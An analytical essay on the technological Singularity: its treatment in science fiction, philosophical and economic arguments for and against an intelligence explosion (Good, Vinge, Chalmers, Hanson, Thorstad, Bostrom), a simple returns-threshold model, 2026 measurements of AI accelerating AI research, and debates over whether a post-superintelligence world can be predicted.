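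An author can use a witness to show what superhuman minds do without having to explain why they do it. Greg Bear does this in *Blood Music*, published as a story in 1983 and as a novel in 1985. A researcher named Vergil Ulam makes his own white blood cells intelligent and injects them into himself to smuggle them out of the laboratory. They multiply, rebuild his body, and spread until they have absorbed nearly everyone in North America. Bear shows much of this through Suzy McKenzie, a slow-witted young woman whom the cells leave unchanged in an almost empty New York. She sees what they have done to the buildings and to her family but can make little sense of it. SF Encyclopedia groups such immune witnesses with the animals in other stories, including the chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!"

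In *Accelerando* (2005), the British novelist Charles Stross follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century and the Singularity. Manfred Macx begins as a wandering inventor in a world much like the reader's. His daughter Amber travels to another star, and her son Sirhan lives in a habitat floating in Saturn's atmosphere. Meanwhile, according to a review on the website Fourmilab, machines turn a substantial part of the solar system's mass into computing material. The family's members can copy their minds and come back from the dead, but they still have recognizably human quarrels and affections. Like Suzy watching the cells in *Blood Music*, they see the great minds near the Sun from a distance, but they understand much more of what is happening.

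The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) calls Stross's *Accelerando* "the quintessential novel of the Singularity genre". Vinge thought it was probably the most courageous attempt to walk into the Singularity. He said that it runs from about the 2010s to the 2070s, and that by Stross's own account the scenes set in the 2070s are no longer a serious claim about what such a world would be like.

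Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" appeared in *Analog* in April 1989. A man named Jack tells a woman who loves mountains and cares little for machines about the Singularity, a time when technology will change so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The prospect repels her. But over a very long life she accepts one improvement after another, beginning with a treatment for the ailments of age, until she becomes the kind of mind that would once have frightened her. She has an ordinary reason for each step, so readers can sympathize with each decision even if they would have refused the whole sequence at the start.

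A friend of Vinge's who worked in robotics made the same point as an objection. He accepted everything Vinge predicted except that the result would be unintelligible, because he thought it would make sense to anyone whose own intelligence was rising with it. "I intend to ride that curve," he said. Vinge agreed that enhanced people would understand their world. But this does not help forecasters, who have to make their predictions before their intelligence is enhanced.

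Although Vinge named the Singularity, he was later willing to extend trends about twenty years ahead in a novel that stops short of it. He set *Rainbows End* (2006) in San Diego in 2025, and told Locus in 2008 that the novel was "an entirely straightforward extrapolation of a number of trends".

### "The Rapture for nerds"

A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Some Protestants believe that in the Rapture, Christ will take believers up to heaven and leave everyone else on Earth. In both ideas, some people live forever and others stay behind after a sudden event in the near future, and no one can describe what follows in ordinary terms.

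Pawel Frelik, a scholar of science fiction, wrote in a 2012 review for the Los Angeles Review of Books that MacLeod meant the phrase ironically, but that many stories treat the Singularity as an almost religious event. One of the books he reviewed, *The Rapture of the Nerds* by Stross and Cory Doctorow, bases its plot on the joke. Its hero is a Welsh potter who distrusts technology and has stayed on Earth after his parents uploaded their minds to a vast computer network in space. He eventually testifies before a galactic tribunal considering whether to eliminate everyone who still has a body.

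Vinge disliked attempts to connect the Singularity with religion. He told Blaschke that the Singularity has no new significance for religion until it happens, and that "Religious claims do not need new clothing." The Singularity's resemblance to the Rapture does not show that the forecast is false. People hoped for centuries to fly and to cure the blind, and engineers and surgeons eventually achieved both to some extent. Unlike belief in the Rapture, which depends on scripture, a forecast of superhuman machines depends on claims about hardware and software that anyone can check.

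The comparison is a stronger objection to the claim that nobody can know what comes after the Singularity. Frelik points out that if no one can extrapolate past the event, each vision of what follows "becomes as good as any other". A writer can then predict immortality or extinction, and no critic can call either unlikely. Anyone who accepts that strict limit on foresight should be equally wary of hopeful and frightening predictions.

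Stross's own view changed. According to HiLobrow's *Hadron Age SF (42)*, he said when *Accelerando* came out that mature nanotechnology by the late twenty-first century could be taken "as a given", and that he saw no real practical obstacle to connecting brains directly to computers. He also complained about what the Singularity had done to his profession. *The Punchbowl and the Fishbowl*, a chapter on science fiction after the Singularity, quotes him calling it "this enormous turd that Vernor Vinge crapped into the punchbowl", which anyone who wanted a drink now had to deal with.

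In a 2011 essay, "Three Arguments Against the Singularity", Stross doubted that the event would happen, though he granted that he could not prove a runaway impossible. He argued that people want obedient machines and have little use for ones with human desires and rights. He also expected uploading to meet fierce religious opposition. His first argument is about demand, which is also why airlines never replaced Concorde, but it applies only to machines with wants of their own. A company might still have good reason to build a machine that was superhumanly good at chemistry and wanted nothing.

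### From fiction to forecasting

In his 1993 paper, Vinge said that science fiction writers had felt "an opaque wall across the future" before other people did. He treated their difficulty as early evidence of a limit on everyone's foresight. He inferred that writers cannot portray a world shaped by superhuman minds, and that forecasters cannot predict what writers cannot portray.

The best reason for the first part is a rule that *Vinge's Law* attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was restating Vinge. Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author who knew what such a character would decide could make equally good decisions. Authors can cheat to some extent. They can plant the solution to a puzzle in an earlier chapter, choose only puzzles that the character can solve, or declare that a doubtful plan works. They can also take their time, though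 this helps only with problems they could eventually solve. If a novelist spends 160 hours on a plan that a character produces in ten seconds, the character appears to think 57,600 times as fast. The novelist Larry Niven made a similar point, but still found superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write.

James Wallace Harris, writing in Classics of Science Fiction, calls Campbell's refusal "silly". He notes that Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed, as well as *Slan*, A. E. van Vogt's novel about a persecuted superhuman race. He also mentions Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation turns a man with an intellectual disability into a genius, and Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, whose genetically altered people need less sleep and so have more time to learn. These examples show that Campbell's sentence was too broad, but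 they are weaker evidence against Vinge because, as Harris says, Keyes's hero only reaches the highest levels of existing human ability. The comparison with space travel fails for the same reason, since the astronauts in those stories thought like their readers.

Harris is more persuasive when he suggests starting from what a being can perceive and do, instead of trying to imagine how it feels to be one. Chiang had written a story of this kind in 2000, first published in *Nature* and later titled "The Evolution of Human Science". It takes the form of a short article and has no characters. Enhanced people have advanced so far beyond ordinary scientists that the scientists now spend their careers interpreting discoveries they could not have made. Chiang describes none of the discoveries, but he makes a fairly specific conjecture about what would happen to the scientific profession.

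The second part of the inference is much weaker, because a novel and a forecast have different requirements. A novel needs scenes, conversations, motives and what Vinge called "human-size characters" for readers to care about. A forecast may need only one number or a yes or no. Someone who predicts that machines will produce most new mathematics by 2040 does not have to understand any of the proofs. *Vinge's Law* itself makes this distinction with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A spectator who could predict each of its moves could play as well as it did, but a much weaker player could predict that it would usually win.

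Readers are also part of the difficulty. Vinge regretted that he and his readers were "not post-human", and Frelik writes that authors must make the new world seem alien while keeping it comprehensible. A perfectly accurate account of the year 2200 might make a terrible novel if nothing in it resembled a human life, but a demographer or an economist could still learn a great deal from it.

Writers' ability to portray a future also does not show that they can predict it. They have described colonies on Mars in convincing detail for more than a century, yet nobody lives there. Nor does being able to understand a world mean being able to foresee it, as Vinge's example of Mark Twain shows. In small matters, prediction is also possible without understanding, since a dog may know when its owner will come home without having any idea what a job is.

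Chiang objects that people have turned a limit on stories into a claim about reality. He writes that superintelligence, as a purely fictional idea, restricts the kinds of narrative people can tell about it, but that for those who expect it to exist, it becomes "an end to human narratives altogether". He told Billy Perrigo of TIME that a computer able to make itself smarter is a really interesting story idea, but that hearing people discuss it as something that will happen is "just jarring". His reaction is not an argument against the forecast, because an idea's history in fiction has no bearing on whether engineers can carry it out. But his criticism of the inference is sound, because the trouble writers have with superhuman minds shows only what would follow if such minds existed, and gives no reason to expect them by any particular date.

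Vinge thought that many people had run into the problem "for the most part independently", which would make their agreement stronger evidence. But he also came to see his early work as a product of ideas that Good and others had already introduced. Writers who read one another's work and share the assumption that intelligence will keep rising are likely to run into the same problem.

*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* relates the problem to Popper's distinction between technological prediction and historical prophecy. Popper accepted conditional predictions of what will happen if people build something in a certain way, but rejected prophecies of what will happen whatever they do. The paper places the Singularity on the border between the two, because its believers treat it both as something people will make and as proof of the permanent limits of human reason. The devices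 in the novels are mostly conditional. Vinge worked out what might follow if intelligence had a ceiling, and Stiegler what might follow if people accepted enhancement gradually. Neither had to claim that the condition would be met.

Broderick returned to the Singularity and science fiction in "Terrible Angels" (2012), an essay in a journal symposium on the philosopher David Chalmers. (A collection published in 2000 includes an essay of his with nearly the same title.) He fairly complains that commentators deny Vinge proper credit when they trace the idea to von Neumann's conversation with Ulam. But Campbell has an earlier claim, as Chalmers acknowledged. Campbell wrote about machines that build better machines in "The Last Evolution" (1932), three decades before he told Vinge that nobody could write about an enhanced human.

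Broderick's most direct argument for a limit to foresight is that if technology advances through a series of ever faster S-curves, there is no "pattern of reasoned expectation" and no particular disaster to deplore in advance, only "opacity". But the curves alone do not support this, since Vinge had used the same picture to defend the steady trend in computing. The opacity must come from not knowing what the next technology will be, or from minds that people cannot understand.

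The same essay contains a warning for writers who respond to the wall by extrapolating more boldly. In 1961 the engineer and novelist G. Harry Stine published the article "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", and in 1985 he followed it with "Science Fiction Is Still Too Conservative!" Broderick, who calls Stine's earlier projections "wildly optimistic and erroneous", asked him in 1996 what he thought by then. Stine answered that science fiction was "STILL too conservative", without discussing the projections.

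## The intelligence explosion as a formal argument

The usual argument that superhuman minds will one day exist comes from I. J. Good's 1965 paper. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

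Good's argument relies on a cause that could break existing trends, not on extrapolating them, so past growth rates cannot refute it. But it has two gaps. Good compares the machine with any one person, whereas thousands of people in many companies design a modern chip. A machine could outdo each of them and still do worse than all of them together. Good also doesn't say how much better each new machine would be, or how long it would take to build.

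### Vinge's case in 1993

Vinge quoted Good's passage in his symposium paper and described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent minds;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the human brain.

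He thought that having several routes made the event more likely, but he pointed out that the first three depend on better hardware, so a halt in hardware progress could block all three.

Vinge's main evidence for expecting the event within thirty years was the steady improvement of hardware. But a forecaster also needs to know how much hardware is enough, and experts disagreed about this. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about 15 years and closing the larger one about 50. The date would therefore be uncertain by decades even if the hardware trend were perfectly reliable.

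Vinge supported the runaway with an analogy. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection. People can try out actions in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals.

The analogy gives good reason to think that a new way of solving problems can change the pace of progress by a large factor, but little reason to expect a runaway, because people have had this advantage for tens of thousands of years without designing better brains for themselves. Vinge adds that he sees no reason why superhuman minds would not create still more intelligent ones in even less time, but this repeats Good's argument without filling its gaps.

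### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the Australian philosopher David Chalmers tried to state every assumption in the argument for an intelligence explosion. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises.

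| Premise | Statement | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters). | Engineers could simulate a brain, and evolution produced intelligence without planning it |
| Extension | If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters). | Engineers can usually improve a method that works |
| Amplification | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters). | Good's argument, repeated for each generation of machines |

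It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He chose these long periods because he considered software the main obstacle and did not trust dates extrapolated from hardware trends.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. The definition has to be this narrow because, if it covered anything that might prevent superhuman intelligence, the conclusion would be only that superhuman intelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

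The amplification premise contains most of the argument. Chalmers calls the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator AI₁, and the difference between the two *δ*. Each later machine, AIₙ₊₁, is the work of AIₙ and exceeds it by at least *δ*. The argument then runs:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every *n* above 0, if there is an AIₙ, it will create an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
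3. If this series never ends, it eventually reaches AI++.

Step 2 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". If each machine can design one that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as at the start. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above the starting point.

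Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only over enough generations, perhaps a hundred. He also concedes that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence, since a series that grows by a constant percentage on one scale grows by a constant amount on a logarithmic one.

For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, he gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. This version requires some capacity, such as skill at programming, that improves the ability to create systems with more of the same capacity. Other capacities that people care about, such as skill at science, must also increase with it.

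Chalmers lists what could stop the explosion under three headings:

- **Structural obstacles.** Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, people may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains may diminish.
- **Correlation obstacles.** Machines may get much better at designing machines without getting much better at anything else that matters.
- **Manifestation obstacles.** These are the defeaters. War, accidents or a shortage of resources could interrupt the process, people or machines could lose interest in continuing it, or somebody could actively prevent it.

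Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was active prevention or a lack of will. Vinge had argued that prevention would fail, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else gained them first. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not stop such research, for fear that a foreign power would finish it.

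### Reaching the human level and passing it

The physicist Roger Penrose and others object to the equivalence premise because they think ordinary computation cannot reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could in principle build machines that use them too. Some philosophers say that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence by behavior alone, which is reasonable here because a machine's effect on the world depends on what it does.

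The researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a subtler weakness in the appeal to evolution in a 2012 symposium on the paper. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to consider the question, so people would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet even if it almost always failed elsewhere. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to the symposium, Chalmers (2012) gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation.

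The philosopher Max More accepted the equivalence premise but doubted the extension premise. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's Singularity in which Chislenko took part, More pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not found a way to raise it much, and he questioned why a machine at the same level should do better. Chalmers answers that this depends on how the intelligence came about. People cannot easily improve the method by which they make new people, but programmers can usually improve a program or a learning procedure soon after it first works.

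This answer is convincing for machine learning but not for simulated brains, as Chalmers admits. Once a simulation is accurate, greater accuracy does not make it more intelligent. Engineers would have to alter the simulated brain or run it faster, and Vinge himself doubted that speed alone would be enough. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog time.

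### Easy improvements come first

In the same 1998 discussion, the economist Robin Hanson attacked the amplification premise, arguing that an engineer that makes the easiest improvements to its intelligence first will find the remaining ones harder. He thought many people imagine an engineer whose task is to make itself 1 percent smarter. If that task stays equally hard, each round takes less time and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. Schooling is an example of gains that shrink instead, because schools teach the most valuable ideas first and each further year of study eventually adds less. Computers had made chip designers far more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because chips had become harder to design.

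*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) supports this objection with data. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty drugs approved by US regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept Moore's law going only by raising their research effort about eighteen-fold. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. He argues that the growing difficulty is a property of the pond, so it will remain if machines do the fishing instead of people.

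Chalmers had considered diminishing returns the most serious of the structural obstacles. He answered that a 10 percent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs, and thus to a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation. He cited Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, as evidence. The gap in design ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, he wrote, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

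Thorstad makes two good criticisms of this example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. Second, intelligence is not the same as design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected in the symposium that a series of ever smaller gains would approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each machine must exceed the last by at least *δ*. This is formally correct but leaves open whether such machines can exist. Chalmers knew this, and regretted that none of the 26 contributions focused on the proportionality thesis, on which he thought the whole argument might largely depend. He also reported that a teacher in an audience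 at Berkeley parodied the argument by saying that if a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, there should be a "teaching explosion". A teacher who is 10 percent better does not seem to produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and a defender of Good has to explain why designing machines is different.

Thorstad's remaining data are less decisive. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best steady gains in performance, and cites the Elo ratings of programs that play chess and Go. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten over each such period. Whether that counts as linear or exponential progress depends on the scale, as Chalmers had warned.

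### The returns threshold

Hanson and Thorstad are surely right that returns to research diminish, in the sense that each further doubling of capability takes more work than the last. But an explosion can still happen if the work required grows more slowly than capability does. Let *E* be all the research effort that has gone into AI so far, and let *A* be the capability of the resulting systems, measured by how much research they can do in a month on a fixed stock of computers. Suppose that each doubling of *E* multiplies *A* by 2^*r*, so that

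*A* = *cE*^*r*

where *c* is a constant. If AI systems do all the research, effort accumulates at a rate equal to their capability:

*dE/dt* = *cE*^*r*

Each doubling of *E* takes twice as much new work as the last, but the systems doing the work have become 2^*r* times as productive, so it takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long. The threshold is *r* = 1, where doubling effort doubles capability and growth is exponential. The doublings come faster and faster if *r* is higher, as in hyperbolic growth, and more and more slowly if it is lower.

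The table compares an *r* of 0.5 with an *r* of 1.5. In both cases the first doubling of effort takes a year, and capability starts at 1.

| Doubling of effort | *r* = 0.5: months taken | Capability | *r* = 1.5: months taken | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 1.4 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 2nd | 17 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 3rd | 24 | 2.8 | 6 | 23 |
| 4th | 34 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 64 |
| 5th | 48 | 5.7 | 3 | 181 |

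With an *r* of 1.5, capability rises a hundredfold in 32 months, and the formula reaches infinity after 41 months. With an *r* of 0.5, the same rise takes about 239 years. The machines still improve without limit below the threshold, so superhuman intelligence would arrive eventually, but the claim that it would come "soon after", within decades, fails.

The history of chips shows that research productivity can fall even when *r* is well above 1. From 1971 to 2014, the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times, while yearly research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. If cumulative effort grew as fast as yearly effort, components doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, which gives an *r* of about 5.

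But doubling the number of components on a chip does not double research ability. If that took 32 times as many components, *r* would be almost exactly 1. Nobody knows the right conversion from components to research ability, and Thorstad's point about slow gains from hardware matters most here.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a similar model. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (the design effort applied) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of further improvement). Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might fall as intelligence rises. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity in 18 months.

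Bostrom supported his example by supposing that systems had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, and that adding components does not increase intelligence proportionally. Both replies are correct, so Bostrom's example has little support. An explosion does require recalcitrance to fall, but it can fall much more slowly than he assumed. In his example, recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles. With an *r* of 1.5, it falls by only about a fifth per doubling, which is still enough for an explosion.

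### Experiments and institutions

The calculation assumes that a machine twice as capable does research twice as fast. Max More denied this and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that very fast minds would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work.

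The formula can account for More's objection. Suppose that doubling capability multiplies the speed of research by only 2^*s*, with *s* below 1 because part of the work must wait for something else. An explosion then requires *r* × *s* to exceed 1. If *s* is 0.5, the case with an *r* of 1.5 no longer meets this condition, and the second doubling of effort takes about 14 months instead of 8.5.

The limit is even tighter when part of the work cannot speed up at all. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which one-tenth of the steps cannot become faster, so the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast, however much the other steps improve.

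This objection is weaker for much of AI research than for drug development, which requires trials on living patients. Much of AI research consists of writing programs and testing them on computers, so it has fewer outside delays, though the tests still need chips and electricity. More's points about companies and customers apply mainly to how quickly superhuman machines would change the rest of the world. He also conceded that technological progress would probably accelerate and that large gains in intelligence might take decades. Chalmers's premises also permit gains that take decades, because their time limits are generous.

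### AI research in 2026

Companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up its own development. From August to October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, let the evaluation group METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

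The main measurement uses an index that combines many ability tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4.

METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, though it is very uncertain about that figure. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

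METR found no strong sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months. This is the finding that bears most directly on diminishing returns, but outsiders cannot check it well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Individual output has grown much more than the pace of progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could do, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Research output grows less than code output because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If coding takes four-sevenths of a researcher's time and becomes eight times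 as fast, while everything else stays the same, total output only doubles.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without help. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents completing 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of those to write code for running finished models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so part of the rise may not reflect greater ability.

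The Russian technology site ixbt.com adds two figures from the same report in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents' working time per researcher had grown elevenfold, while OpenAI's version of the capability index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. An outside estimate for the whole field since late 2024 was 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate was 17 percent higher, a small difference compared with the elevenfold increase in use. Much of that use is too recent to have affected finished models, so the gap between use and progress may narrow. But OpenAI cautioned in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress behind such measures.

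Google DeepMind saw even less effect. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. However, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains in an interview that appeared on November 29. Progress may have changed in the meantime, or he may have meant something broader than the index measures. His remark is weaker evidence than the measurements, but those come from the company itself.

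These reports are good evidence for part of Good's mechanism. More capable AI has probably sped up AI research at one leading company, at least. Chalmers noted that the process need not begin at the human level, so this speedup can matter even while the agents fail at many tasks.

The amplification premise requires machines to design their successors, and the reports do not yet show this. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. At OpenAI, the central ideas behind the latest models still came mainly from people. So far, the process looks more like what Vinge called intelligence amplification, in which computers make people more capable. He expected this to be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence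 than building a separate machine mind.

We also can't tell from a doubling in the pace of progress whether *r* is above or below 1. Suppose that research effort has grown steadily for years, and AI then doubles it once and contributes nothing further. Capability would at first improve twice as fast, whatever the value of *r*. But the running total of effort would also grow faster, and each further doubling of capability would need more work. By the time effort had doubled again on its old trend, capability would be improving only a third faster than before AI helped. If *r* is above 1 and machines do more and more of the work, the pace should instead keep rising. One year of faster progress at Anthropic is consistent with both cases.

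## Whether anything can be known beyond superhuman minds

Suppose machines do come to outthink people, whether in one year or over a century. Vinge made a further claim about the world that would follow, which is that people today cannot know anything about it. He never laid out the reasoning formally, but this unknowability thesis seems to need four steps:

1. Once superhuman minds exist, they will direct the course of events.
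2. To predict what a mind will do, one has to think as well as it does.
3. People cannot think as well as a superhuman mind.
4. Therefore people cannot predict anything that happens after such minds appear.

Step 3 is true by definition, but the rest of the argument is less certain. Some events do not depend on minds, such as the return of Halley's Comet, expected in 2061. A defender can limit the thesis to events that superhuman minds influence, but it then conflicts with Vinge's own prediction that the arrival of such minds would bring "a throwing-away of all the human rules". Someone who could predict nothing about these minds could not rule out that they would leave human life unchanged.

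Dan Clemmensen, the systems expert who distrusted all dates for the Singularity, defended a more consistent version on an internet mailing list in July 1998. He thought it was impossible to assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do within the laws of physics. Hanson (1998) replied that Clemmensen probably could not think of a way to calculate a black hole's temperature either, but other people could. Clemmensen's failure to find a method is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

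Hanson then offered one of his own papers as an example of mathematical predictions about life after the Singularity. Clemmensen (1998) found it well reasoned but objected that it started from unsupported assumptions about what a superintelligence would want and how it would be organized. This is a better objection, and it applies to most attempts to answer Vinge. Another member of the list, Eugene Leitl (1998), thought such forecasts were dangerous because they made people believe they could plan sensibly for decades of dramatic growth.

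### The exchange of 1998

Hanson wanted to examine the idea more closely than these conversations had. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, including Broderick, Bostrom and Max More. I. J. Good was invited but did not contribute. Vinge answered each commentator, and an open discussion followed on the same mailing list from September 6 to 20.

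Bostrom separated three claims that people made under the name "singularity": that technological progress will become extremely fast (verticality), that minds far beyond human ones will be created (superintelligence), and that nobody can know what comes afterward (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom thought the first two could be true without the third. He regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because it discouraged them from thinking.

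He also pointed out that calling something unpredictable is a much stronger claim than admitting ignorance about it. People who merely know little about a subject can study it. But if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well, since no present action has foreseeable effects on it.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on the future of humanity, had divided the idea differently, and Broderick passed on his three senses of the word:

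- the transcension, in which people change into something completely different and unknowable;
- the inflexion point, at which the great S-curve of progress stops steepening and begins to level off;
- the prediction horizon, or wall, the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what happens.

Unlike a transcension, which is a change in the world, a prediction horizon is a limit on what an observer can foresee. Broderick noted that only the observer's ignorance can make the two look alike. Sandberg considered transcension the most dangerous sense of "singularity" because discussions of it often end with someone saying that nobody can predict anything, just as some believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God.

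If the Singularity is a prediction horizon, its date depends on who is predicting. Bostrom (1997) noted that if he found a way to make one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, then by that definition no Singularity would occur for him, however fast computers improved. During the open discussion, Michael Lorrey argued that people would never reach the horizon, because it would recede as their growing intelligence let them see further.

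Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would regard the change as a horizon, but he preferred the word "singularity". He expected the change to be as large as the difference between a person and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. He also doubted that the person would still be the same individual afterward. He wrote that one could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, but the change is so great that it seems wrong to say the embryo has moved past a horizon.

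Damien Sullivan, another commentator, took Vinge to mean that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities, which is a stronger claim than that they could not predict what would happen. Sullivan observed that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 did no better with 1998. But the twentieth century was not beyond Benjamin Franklin's imagination, since he had already thought of preserving people so that they could be revived later.

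### Predicting from competition and values

Bostrom gave examples of what people could predict about a superintelligence. He expected it to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several independent, competing agents, which he doubted, people could use economics to predict some of their behavior.

The argument from competition requires little knowledge of what superhuman minds want. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of them with equal territory. Only one wants to expand, and it doubles its territory every century while the others stay the same size. After ten centuries the expanding group holds about half of all territory, and after twenty it holds 99.9 percent. A forecaster could predict that most territory would belong to a group that likes expanding without knowing anything about the tastes of the other 999.

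But this works only if the others cannot or will not stop the expanding group. They might agree to forbid expansion, or a single mind might already control everything.

In *Singular Visionary*, an interview in Wired, Vinge suggested that people see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere because other civilizations are "so weird there's no way to interact with them". Bostrom rejected this because he expected advanced civilizations to spread where others could see them. The lack of any sign doesn't show which of them is right, because there may be no other civilizations nearby. In his replies, Vinge partly conceded the point, writing that intelligence destroying itself would explain the silence better than the Singularity would.

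Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was to predict the future from the values of the first superintelligence. People will create it, so they can influence its values, and it will then have the power to make the world fit them. He therefore thought forecasters might list the values that influential people are likely to hold when it is built, work out which state of the world would best satisfy each one, and expect history to settle into one of those states. He called this the track hypothesis. The values need not be sensible. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could exist only to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though it is hard to see why anyone would build one like that.

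Even if forecasters correctly identified what a superintelligence valued, they might be able to predict very little. If it wanted to maximize pleasure, nobody today could say what arrangement of matter would do that or how the resulting experiences would feel. Bostrom admitted both difficulties. He thought posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people in this sense as people are to goldfish, but that people could still predict many aspects of their behavior.

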